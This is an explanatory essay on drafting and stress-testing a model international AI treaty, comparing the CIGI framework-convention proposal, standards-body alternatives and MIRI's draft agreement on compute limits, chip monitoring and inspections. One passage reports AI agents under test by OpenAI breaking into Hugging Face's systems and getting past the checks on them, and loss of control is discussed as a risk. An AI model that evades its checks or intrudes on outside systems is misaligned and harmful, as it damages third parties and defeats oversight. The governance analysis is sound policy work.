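# Drafting a model international AI treaty with states and other stakeholders, and testing it against scenarios

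## What a model AI treaty is

A model treaty is a complete draft agreement written before or outside official negotiations, so that states have a text to adopt, change or reject. It has no legal force, and anyone can write one, including law faculties, think tanks, campaign groups and foreign ministries. A model AI treaty sets out what governments would promise one another about the most powerful AI systems, how they would check on each other, and what would happen if one of them cheated.

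*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) proposes a treaty made up of a framework convention with shared aims and separate protocols with specific duties. To develop this treaty, the paper proposes refining a model text with states and other stakeholders (AI companies, scientists, civil society, the public) and stress-testing its measures under different scenarios. Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare, Dawn Dimowo and Zaheed Kara wrote the paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank.

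### From draft to binding law

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* sets out four conditions. The agreement must be in writing, be governed by international law, be intended to create legal rights and duties, and be made between states or international organisations with the power to make treaties. Its title makes no legal difference, so a "convention", a "protocol" and an "agreement" can all be treaties. A model treaty is in writing but fails the other three conditions, because the people who draft it cannot bind anyone.

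Such a draft must go through six steps to become binding law: mandate, negotiation, adoption, signature, ratification and entry into force. One AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, has already gone through most of them. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of European states, separate from the European Union.

In December 2021 a Council of Europe preparatory committee finished a paper on the possible elements of a legal framework for AI. The organisation's Committee of Ministers then gave a successor committee its mandate, a formal instruction to produce a treaty on a stated subject. Negotiation began in the spring of 2022 and lasted about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Eleven observer states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part, as did 68 representatives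 of civil society and industry, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Adoption, which fixes the form and content of the text, came on 17 May 2024, and states could sign from 5 September.

Signing most multilateral treaties does not make a state a party, meaning a state or organisation that the treaty legally binds. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a signatory usually takes on no positive duties and only has to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty. To do this, the government obtains whatever approval its constitution requires, passes any laws it needs, and deposits a formal document with the treaty's custodian. It generally has no deadline for ratifying.

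Even ratification has no binding effect until the treaty enters into force, and drafters must choose the conditions for that. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states to join. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, needed sixty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by every state on a list in its annex, so any one of them can prevent it from entering into force. An AI treaty would carry the same risk if it required ratification by the leading AI powers, but without that requirement it might enter into force before the states that matter most had joined.

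The Council of Europe's drafters required only five ratifications for the treaty to enter into force, at least three of them from member states. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, still lists only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026, alongside 21 signatories. Since the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two likely reasons for the delay. Domestic approval is slow and dull, and governments may be in no hurry to set up the conference of the parties, a standing forum that would interpret the treaty and oversee its implementation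 once it enters into force.

In September 2026, nearly five years after the elements paper, the convention was still not in force, even though it is fairly undemanding and gives each party a good deal of freedom in how to carry it out.

A model treaty normally comes before the mandate, at the same stage as the elements paper in the European case, but it goes further than such a paper because it contains the actual wording of the duties. It can save time in drafting. It helps much less with ratification, although drafters who show their text to governments early may hear objections that would otherwise come up years later in a parliament.

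### What the text would regulate

These drafts usually deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the ones developers are building to succeed them. A model that counted as frontier AI two years ago may now be ordinary. A few companies train frontier models, in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips.

A treaty binds states, so it reaches these companies indirectly. Each party promises to impose rules on the developers and data centres under its control. Cass-Beggs and colleagues offer sample duties for discussion. One would require a state to prevent anyone under its control from building or running AI that poses an unacceptably high danger to the world's public, unless the international community has authorised it. Another would require states to cooperate with verification, in which parties check that others are keeping to the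 treaty, for instance by monitoring AI facilities.

A drafter then needs some way to tell which models the rules cover. The most common answer is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A widely used rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

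Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, not counting later rounds of training. If the developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ per second and finish the job in nine million seconds, or about 104 days.

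Training compute is attractive to people who write treaties because developers can estimate it before training starts and large runs are hard to hide. Such a run needs a large building, a great many chips and a lot of electricity for months. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty based on a compute threshold. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, information security and management, and an international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

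The weakness of a compute threshold is that compute is only a proxy for danger. Cass-Beggs and colleagues treat it as one proxy among several, alongside tests of what a model can do, and they describe methods for assessing risk as still in their infancy. No one knows exactly where to set the threshold, either. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes many of its own numerical thresholds as guesses. It also says that such details might not belong in the treaty, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the specifics of inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

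### Why a treaty, and why not

Proponents of an AI treaty start from harms that cross borders, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues concentrate on two. The first is weaponisation, where somebody uses AI to help engineer a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. The second is loss of control, where an AI system pursues goals its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. In both cases, a government that regulates its own companies perfectly may still be unable to protect its citizens from a model trained elsewhere.

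In 2024 this argument rested largely on trends and expert concern, but there is now more evidence. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents got past the checks on them and harmed an outside company, though the incident was not a catastrophe. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) counts it among the reasons for the present urgency.

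The benefits of AI get less attention than the risks, though for many countries they may be the better reason to negotiate a treaty. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect markets to leave poorer countries behind, and note that 37 percent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91 percent in Europe. They also expect too little investment in things that help everyone but earn little, such as some vaccines and green technologies. A treaty could commit states to widen access, pay for such goods and share the income from AI. They argue that states and companies will more readily promise to give up part of a gain before they have it. They also question the legitimacy of letting a handful of people in a few rich countries make decisions whose risks fall on everybody.

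The United States government takes the opposing view, that national law or voluntary commitments by companies are enough. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express. Days later the White House announced a voluntary accord in which companies pledged to monitor their models internally, use outside auditors and have independent board oversight.

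There are decent arguments on this side. Regulators and courts enforce national law, while most treaties have little comparable enforcement. A state that accepts limits takes a risk if its rivals do not accept them as quickly. International processes are also slow. According to the same column, a UN expert group on cyberspace first met in 2004 and produced its eleven norms of responsible behaviour, all voluntary, in 2015. The columnist wants international rules but would prefer several layers of them to a single treaty.

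Cass-Beggs and colleagues themselves accept that governments can manage many AI issues at home. The disagreement is over whether severe harm can start in one jurisdiction and spread to another, and whether companies and states will keep voluntary promises when breaking them would give them an advantage. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr think voluntary commitments are inadequate, according to PYMNTS's summary of their commentary, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They propose that middle-sized powers make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and audits, an approach that does not depend on a treaty with the United States or China.

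The proponents seem right about coverage. A pledge covers only the companies that made it, and national law mostly stops at the border. But a treaty that states sign and do not ratify covers nobody, and the European example shows how easily that happens. Treaties also work through national law, so the two are not strict alternatives. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe's convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's duties to private companies through its existing AI Act.

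### Refining and stress-testing a text

The CIGI paper is a proposal and contains no finished treaty articles. It acknowledges that further research and dialogue must settle which duties states should adopt, and that monitoring and enforcement need more work. Engagement with stakeholders is meant to fill these gaps, and stress testing is meant to show whether the resulting measures would work in hard conditions. The paper does not include a stress test, but it describes, in a paragraph each, how the protocol on safety might operate in two opposite futures, one with slow progress and good control techniques, the other with fast progress and no reliable control.

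They want to do this early because governments that face a sudden AI crisis without a plan may adopt ill-considered or counterproductive measures. A text that people have already debated and tested gives ministers a better option. One objection is that an early text rests on assumptions about AI that quickly become outdated. Their answer is to adopt an agreement soon and improve it step by step, which only works if someone keeps checking which parts need updating.

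Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders called on 21 September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier models and asked UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States and China did not sign the call, but that same week they agreed on their own dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Governments were therefore discussing common rules without an agreed text.

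A stress test checks whether a proposed measure still works under difficult but possible conditions. People easily confuse it with a legal review or a forecast. To see the difference, suppose a draft reads: "No party shall permit the training of an AI model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP unless independent auditors have approved the developer's safety measures."

A lawyer reviewing this clause checks whether its terms are clear and whether it conflicts with other agreements. For example, does "training" include later adjustments to a finished model? If a company from one country rents a data centre in another, which government has "permitted" the training?

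A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, such as a company in a given country crossing 10²⁵ FLOP next year. That probability alone doesn't show whether the clause is any good.

In a stress test, the examiner assumes a troublesome condition and works out its consequences. Suppose researchers discover a training method ten times as efficient as the current one. The model in the earlier example took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, well above the threshold. With the new method, a developer could train a model with the same dangerous abilities using 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. No auditor would examine it, so the clause would fail at its purpose even though every party complied.

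The lawyer could have approved every word of that clause. The forecaster might have given such a discovery a one in ten chance, but the flaw would still be worth fixing, because a treaty is easy to change while it is being drafted. The drafters could let a technical body lower the threshold every year, or add a test of the model's abilities as a second trigger. They would then have to test the revised clause against another condition, such as a developer who splits one training run across data centres in four countries, because a fix for better algorithms may not address that.

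## A framework convention with protocols

The CIGI paper puts governments' promise to keep dangerous AI under control in a framework convention, and compute thresholds such as 10²⁵ FLOP in a protocol that each state joins separately. The promise could stand for decades, but a threshold may need changing every year. If both were in one treaty, drafters would have to reopen the whole text to change the threshold.

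### How the two levels work

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas write that a framework convention normally contains three kinds of clauses. Some set the objectives of the whole system. Others impose broad duties, such as taking "measures" or developing policies, which bind every party once the convention is in force, even if they are vague. The rest create the bodies that maintain the system and through which states negotiate the protocols, usually a secretariat and a conference of the parties.

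The agreements on the ozone layer follow this pattern. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to take appropriate measures to protect the layer but did not commit to cutting any particular chemical. They did that two years later in the Montreal Protocol, which set dates for freezing and then halving the use of CFCs, gases common at the time in refrigerators and spray cans.

The UN climate convention of 1992 has the same structure. Its parties agreed to aim for a safe level of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then gave industrialised countries numerical limits on their emissions. The United States ratified the convention but never the protocol, so it had the general duties and a seat at the conference of the parties, but no binding target under Kyoto.

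Ratifying a convention does not commit a state to any of its protocols, but most protocols are open only to states that have already joined the convention. A country could join an AI convention and its protocol on sharing benefits without joining its protocol on safety. It would then have no safety obligations beyond the convention's general promises.

### The CIGI convention

Cass-Beggs and colleagues would give the convention one overall objective of beneficial, safe and inclusive AI on behalf of all humanity. They divide this objective into three aims and sketch nine possible protocols.

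| Aim | Possible protocols |
|---|---|
| Realise and share the benefits of AI | Fair access to safe AI tools and skills; use of AI for global public goods; sharing of the gains from AI |
| Reduce global risks | Public safety, including weaponisation and loss of control; concentration of power over AI; AI "super-persuasion" and freedom of thought; military use |
| Make decisions inclusively | Legitimate decisions on future AI that affects everyone; worldwide reflection on sentient AI and on AI that matches people at most mental tasks |

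The list is only an illustration, and the paper accepts that existing agreements may already cover some of these topics.

Most of the convention's principles, such as cooperation, equity and proportionality, would be easy for states to accept. A harder one is that joint action should be strong enough to achieve the objectives fully while intruding as little as possible on state sovereignty, because governments will disagree about how much intrusion is necessary. Another is that parties should prepare for the worst case and stay ready to adapt to milder ones, which is close to an instruction to stress-test.

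The convention would set up a conference of the parties and procedures for reviewing implementation, encouraging compliance and settling disputes. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving other institutions to the protocols, so that arguments about them do not delay the convention.

### The Protocol on AI Safety

Cass-Beggs and colleagues design only the public safety protocol in detail. They want states to negotiate it early because the harm could be catastrophic and might be only a few years away. They also think states may find it easier to agree on avoiding mass death than on most other AI questions. The protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk they pose to the public worldwide.

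| Assessed risk | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions. Each government regulates as it likes, though shared liability rules might still apply. |
| Manageable | A licence for everyone who develops or uses the system. National regulators could issue it, following global standards on matters such as outside safety tests and protection of the model against theft. |
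| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system. |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safety and control methods exist. |

The labels are slightly confusing, since a "tolerable" risk is worse than a "manageable" one. The joint laboratory is meant to stop companies and countries from racing each other and cutting corners on safety.

Five institutions would run this system, and states could create them or adapt existing bodies. Suppose a company wants to train a model that might help an amateur make a pathogen. A political council has already decided how much risk the world should accept in each tier. A scientific commission estimates how risky this type of model is. If the model falls in the licensing tier, the company applies to a national body that an international agency has accredited. In a country with no such body, the agency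 can issue the license itself.

If the model falls in the next tier up, the company cannot build it. The laboratory could, but only if the agency recommends it, the council authorises it and the likely benefit to the world justifies the risk. If a government let the company build it anyway, the agency would recommend a response, an adjudicator would hear any dispute between states, and the council would decide on enforcement.

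This arrangement separates the political question of how much risk to accept from the technical question of how much risk a given model carries. For the political question, Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to risk limits in other dangerous industries. Nuclear plants, for example, typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 per year.

The technical question is harder, because nobody can yet measure an AI model's risk that precisely. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that regulators rely on the most cautious estimates in a reasonable range. Suppose the council set the licensing limit at one in 10,000 per year, and expert estimates for a model ran from one in a million to one in a thousand. The most cautious estimate is ten times the limit, so the company could not get a licence, even if most experts thought the model safe. This approach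 is meant to push developers to fund better methods of measuring risk. It would also give great power to whichever expert has the highest estimate, so a model text would need a rule on whose estimates count as reasonable.

The laboratory would end the race to build the most capable AI by putting that AI in one place, but concentration of power over AI is one of the problems listed for a protocol. The paper also proposes no voting rule for the council that would control what the laboratory may build, and states are unlikely to agree to the laboratory until they know who could outvote them.

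### Breadth against depth

Villalobos and Maas think the greatest advantage of a framework convention is its breadth. They think that without one, countries might split into two camps. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, in terms loose enough to protect their lead. Countries that felt excluded, perhaps led by China, might make a separate agreement on sharing benefits and strictly controlling risks. A convention with general commitments on both subjects could keep both groups in one treaty.

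A similar split has since begun. In 2026 China announced a World AI Cooperation Organization of 38 countries to help developing countries build and use AI, according to *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA*, a commentary in the Argentine newspaper Perfil. The United States has its own groupings, including one called Pax Silica, and is preparing to press their members to choose a side, according to a Bengali version of the commentary, Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*. Both versions present the Chinese-led group as a way to promote development and gain influence, with little sign of the strict risk controls that Villalobos and Maas imagined. Even so, the division makes a shared convention more useful, though probably harder to agree on.

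A broad text also gives drafters time to learn. Early rules for a new technology rest on guesses, and multilateral treaties are very difficult to amend, so a detailed treaty could lock in those guesses for decades. General promises require little of governments, which helps bring in many states quickly, and drafters can add the details when they have better evidence.

A broad convention has shallower obligations. General duties set a minimum that ambitious governments can exceed, but others may treat it as all they have to do. Some may ratify the convention and then refuse every protocol that would burden them. Villalobos and Maas warn that such a convention could create an illusion of global regulation and crowd out better solutions.

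They therefore recommend a hybrid, with general promises across the whole field and detailed duties wherever states already agree. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, set detailed rules on transporting waste but left liability for a protocol. An AI hybrid would also allow some checking of compliance from the start, which the conference of the parties could develop without waiting for a protocol. The convention would list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and offer economic rewards for compliance, such as access to other members' markets or to some of the benefits of AI.

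How well the hybrid works depends on what states agree on. Villalobos and Maas suggest prohibitions, for example on highly advanced AI that can plan over long periods, that might pursue the wrong goals or that people could easily misuse. That looks optimistic now that companies sell AI agents designed to carry out long tasks on their own. Chatham House, a British research institute, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present for both leading powers. It argues that the United States prefers national rules and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

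The Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) found near-term cooperation most feasible on incident reporting, shared classifications of risk and help for countries that lack expertise, because none of these requires anyone to reveal technical secrets. A realistic hybrid might therefore start with a binding duty to report serious AI incidents and leave prohibitions to the safety protocol.

The list of future protocols needs similar caution, because states can keep a promise to negotiate without ever agreeing on anything. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its parties since 1970 to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons. A deadline helps only if missing it has a consequence, such as an interim rule that takes effect automatically.

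### Other ways to organise the rules

A single detailed treaty would put every important duty in one text. Treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to take this form, and Villalobos and Maas find that they usually have stronger means of implementation than framework conventions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty itself obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. A state that ratifies such a treaty cannot accept only the general promises and avoid the more demanding duties. But having to accept everything at once may keep some states from joining, and the details are difficult to change later.

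Separate treaties on separate issues would let governments act on the issues where they agree. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), which draws on 714 policy documents from four international organisations, favours cooperation in specific domains over comprehensive agreement on broad principles. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for a single global AI institution was fading because the problems and the parties involved were too varied.

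Governments can trade one issue against another much more easily within one convention than across several unconnected treaties. For example, a poorer country may see little reason to accept limits on AI that it cannot afford to build anyway, unless the same negotiation also gives it access to the technology. Separate treaties also let states choose whichever forum suits them.

Others would settle for minimum safeguards and let each country write its own rules around them. Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, an Italian opinion piece, asks for three things for systems above a certain level of capability: someone clearly responsible for any harm, independent evaluators not chosen by the company, and people with the authority and technical means to stop the system. It cites the precedent of 1963, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere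 while they went on competing. It also reports that President Trump rejected global AI rules at a summit in Shenzhen but then spoke of "common guardrails" with China, so a short list may suit current politics. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from a security policy centre in Geneva, argues from history that rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all grew from narrow, practical steps.

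Minimum safeguards do not remove the need for verification. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not depend on trust between the two powers. But restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. An American evaluator's assurance that an American company can switch off its model will not give Beijing that confidence.

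### Trager's standards body

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026 that governments skip the treaty for now. They would instead set up an international body that writes AI safety standards and certifies the countries whose laws meet them (Trager 2026, in the article's Greek translation, *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*). Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. The idea builds on Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023), who proposed an organisation that certifies jurisdictions instead of companies.

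The model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Lawfare's *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of political scientist Julia Morse's book, describes it as a voluntary body that had 65 staff in Paris in 2022 and whose members have no binding treaty duties. FATF assesses countries' laws and regulators, not individual banks, and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a blacklist.

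Banks do most of the enforcing. A bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to process dollar payments, so many banks leave blacklisted countries, which puts pressure on those governments to fix their laws. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

Trager proposes that the AI body require countries to ban models that pose serious biological risks, make companies undergo outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. The body could check most of this by reading each country's published laws. Members could refuse to buy AI services from badly regulated countries or to supply those countries. For example, the Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines, and South Korea could withhold its memory systems.

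Laws do not show what companies are doing, so Trager gives the banks' role to the firms that rent out computing power. These firms would check activity on their own systems for violations and report them, according to the Bulgarian outlet Actualno's summary of the article. If every member country imposed the same duty, no provider would lose customers by complying.

The proposal's main advantage is speed, since Trager thinks governments could build the body within months. He argues that it would be worthwhile even if the United States and China stayed out at first, because American and Chinese companies would want to keep selling in Europe, India, Japan and the Gulf. The proposal resembles LaForge and Orr's plan, in which middle powers would make market access conditional on safety.

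Its weak point is its limited influence over those two powers, which together have more than four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. To get them to join, Trager would give both permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but would still hold them to the standards. Either power could then block its own listing, unless the rules exclude a country from decisions about itself.

FATF's record with great powers is also uncertain. It was evaluating the United States in March 2026, and Just Security's *The Financial Action Task Force* presents it as one of the few influential outside checks on Washington. Bullough, in *Can a Task Force set up to punish the little guy*, is more doubtful and notes that the United States has broken its promise to make shell companies more transparent. The threat of losing access to dollars cannot work the same way against the country that issues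 them. An AI blacklist would face a similar problem with a country that makes much of its own AI technology.

Trager accepts that the body could not match the inspections used in nuclear arms control or stop a secret government programme without chip tracking and on-site checks. The body is meant to prepare for stronger measures, including a later treaty-based organisation. The two proposals could therefore fit together, with a safety protocol later making the standards body's early work binding.

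### Does a framework convention delay binding duties?

Under a framework convention, states take on most of their specific duties only after a second round of negotiation and ratification. The UN climate convention entered into force in 1994, but the Kyoto Protocol didn't take effect until 2005, and the Paris Agreement until 2016. The biodiversity convention's protocols on biosafety and genetic resources took effect ten and twenty-one years after the convention itself. Villalobos and Maas cite research that partly blames slow cuts in emissions on the climate convention's lack of concrete duties. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think dangerous AI could be a few years away, and if so, a delay as long as Kyoto's eleven years would bring the specific duties into force too late.

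The ozone agreements had the same two-step form but moved much faster. Governments concluded the Montreal Protocol less than three years after the Vienna Convention, and it entered into force less than four months after the convention did. The two-step form therefore does not make a long delay inevitable.

One explanation is that the dispute between states causes both the delay and the choice of a framework convention. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, argues that states resort to a framework convention when they are already deadlocked, so the protocols are bound to be difficult. On this view, a single climate treaty with binding targets would have stalled in 1992. Single treaties can stall. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force less than two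 years after it opened for signature.

The subject probably mattered more than the form. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside. Every economy, however, depended on fossil fuels. AI resembles both. Few companies can train frontier models, and they depend on a handful of chip suppliers, which makes trade restrictions plausible. But a great deal of money and military advantage is at stake, and a government that gives up a powerful model has no harmless substitute.

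Drafters cannot remove that conflict of interest, but they can shorten the wait between the two rounds. A model text could include the safety protocol in full, ready for signature on the same day as the convention. Governments might still sign the convention but not the protocol. To discourage this, the drafters could open the benefit-sharing protocol only to states that have joined the safety protocol.

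## Draft treaty texts compared

A safety protocol that states could sign on the same day as the convention would need finished articles. Researchers outside government have been writing such articles since 2023, and most of them want to stop anyone from building an AI system that people cannot control. An inspector in a data centre cannot apply this aim, so drafters have to turn it into things that people can define, count and check.

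The most complete draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe. Its Technical Governance Team published a fifteen-article agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) gives the same numerical limits. The drafters looked for precedents mostly in nuclear and chemical arms control.

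| Article | Subject | A precedent the drafters cite |
|---|---|---|
| I | Ban on developing superintelligence | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article I |
| II, IV | Definitions and limits on training | 1974 treaty capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons |
| III | Governing council and technical body | Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| V | Gathering AI chips in monitored sites | START I, the 1991 treaty on US and Soviet nuclear arsenals |
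| VI | Monitoring chip production | Inspections at missile factories under a 1987 treaty |
| VII | Checking what chips are doing | IAEA cameras and sensors in nuclear plants |
| VIII | Limits on research | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| IX | Checking the limits on research | A centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work |
| X | Intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections | Chemical Weapons Convention |
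| XI | Disputes | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII | Sanctions, sabotage and military action | UN Charter, Chapter VII |
| XIII | Tests of new models | IAEA reports on nuclear technology |
| XIV | Amendments and reviews | Five-yearly reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| XV | Withdrawal | Chemical Weapons Convention |

### From an aim to a number

Article I commits each party not to develop artificial superintelligence and to stop anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so. The drafters modeled this commitment on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promise not to hand over weapons or help others get them. They went further because nobody knows at what point AI development becomes irreversible. Parties would also have to avoid activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence.

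The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so under Article II the parties presume that a developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to show how much computing the developer used and that it had no authorisation, without proving its intent.

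"AI" is hard to define too. The drafters adapted a definition from a US Senate bill on whistleblowers and think it may be too broad, because it might cover a spellchecker. A definition restricted to machine learning would be neater but would encourage people to pursue superintelligence by other methods.

The duties cover everything under a party's jurisdiction. States outside the treaty have no duties under it, but parties would normally refuse to sell them AI chips and could not impede reasonable efforts to stop those states from building superintelligence. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could not easily become a party, so the drafters suggest that it declare itself bound by the treaty, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

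Article IV contains the core duty, with limits that depend on training compute:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train without oversight.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model unless the agreement's technical body grants an exception, for example for self-driving cars or medical tools.
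- Nobody may run more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training, meaning further training of a model that already exists.

These limits are low enough that a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, like the one in the first section's example, would be at 36 times the ban's threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, would be at about three times the threshold. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. People could keep using those models, but no company could train a successor on that scale. The drafters set the limits below the level they consider dangerous to allow for improvements in algorithms. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

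Inspectors can count FLOP only if they know where the chips are. Under Article V, any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in 625,000 seconds, or about a week. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore train a model big enough to need approval without anyone noticing, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach that limit in under three hours.

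Parties would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and need approval to move chips. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips.

### Who decides and who can block

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement and decide by consensus. Either member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips and update thresholds. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

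An earlier version of the text, on the companion site to the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, shared power more widely. It gave every party one vote in a conference and set up a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. The newer design is probably more acceptable to the United States and China. It is much less attractive to other states, because an amendment takes effect as soon as its council agrees on it. India, for example, could become bound by terms it had not accepted when it joined.

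The change also weakened inspections. In the earlier version, a majority of the council could send inspectors to a suspicious site at short notice. The newer version requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. Drafters could fix the problem by denying the suspected state a vote. In a council of two, each power could then order inspections of the other at will, so the draft's cap of 20 inspections per country per year would become an important limit.

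Findings of violation have the same weakness. A party that suspects another can demand an explanation within five days and then ask the council to rule. The council can order extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions, but it cannot do any of this to either of its two members without that member's consent.

Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could act alone, using sabotage or military strikes if milder measures have failed or time is short. The council would review the action only afterwards. A party could therefore launch an air strike on American or Chinese data centres without the consent of the government concerned, even though an official finding against either government would require that government's consent. MIRI argues that frightened states may attack regardless of what a treaty permits,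 so it is better to offer them alternatives and set limits on force.

A treaty probably could not authorise such strikes. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and training an AI model is hard to describe as one. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, and a treaty generally cannot take rights away from states that never joined it. The drafters admit on the If Anyone Builds It website that they are "not well-versed in international law" and expect governments and experts to write the real text.

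None of the fifteen articles sets the conditions for entry into force, although several deadlines are counted from that date. The basic condition is easy to add, since there are only two founding members and both would have to ratify. Negotiators would still have to decide whether the limits should bind those two immediately or only after the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines have joined.

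Withdrawal requires twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year the departing state would have to destroy or hand over its large chip clusters and its chip-making machines. Other states could still attack its AI facilities afterwards. The drafters found no ready precedent for terms this strict. A government that wanted to race for superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its data centres first, and the terms might deter honest governments from joining.

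The agreement has no end date, and its articles set no condition for loosening the limits. The drafters suggest some conditions in the accompanying report, such as several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Without such a condition in the articles, either power could keep the limits in place forever by vetoing any change.

### Limits on research, and other costs

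Better algorithms can make a compute limit ineffective, so Article VIII also restricts research. The earlier wording, in *If Anyone Builds It*, covers any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that would make them more capable or AI development more efficient. It also covers AI research beyond machine learning. The newer wording covers only better AI chips, ways of training outside monitored sites, and training methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computing needed for it. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted.

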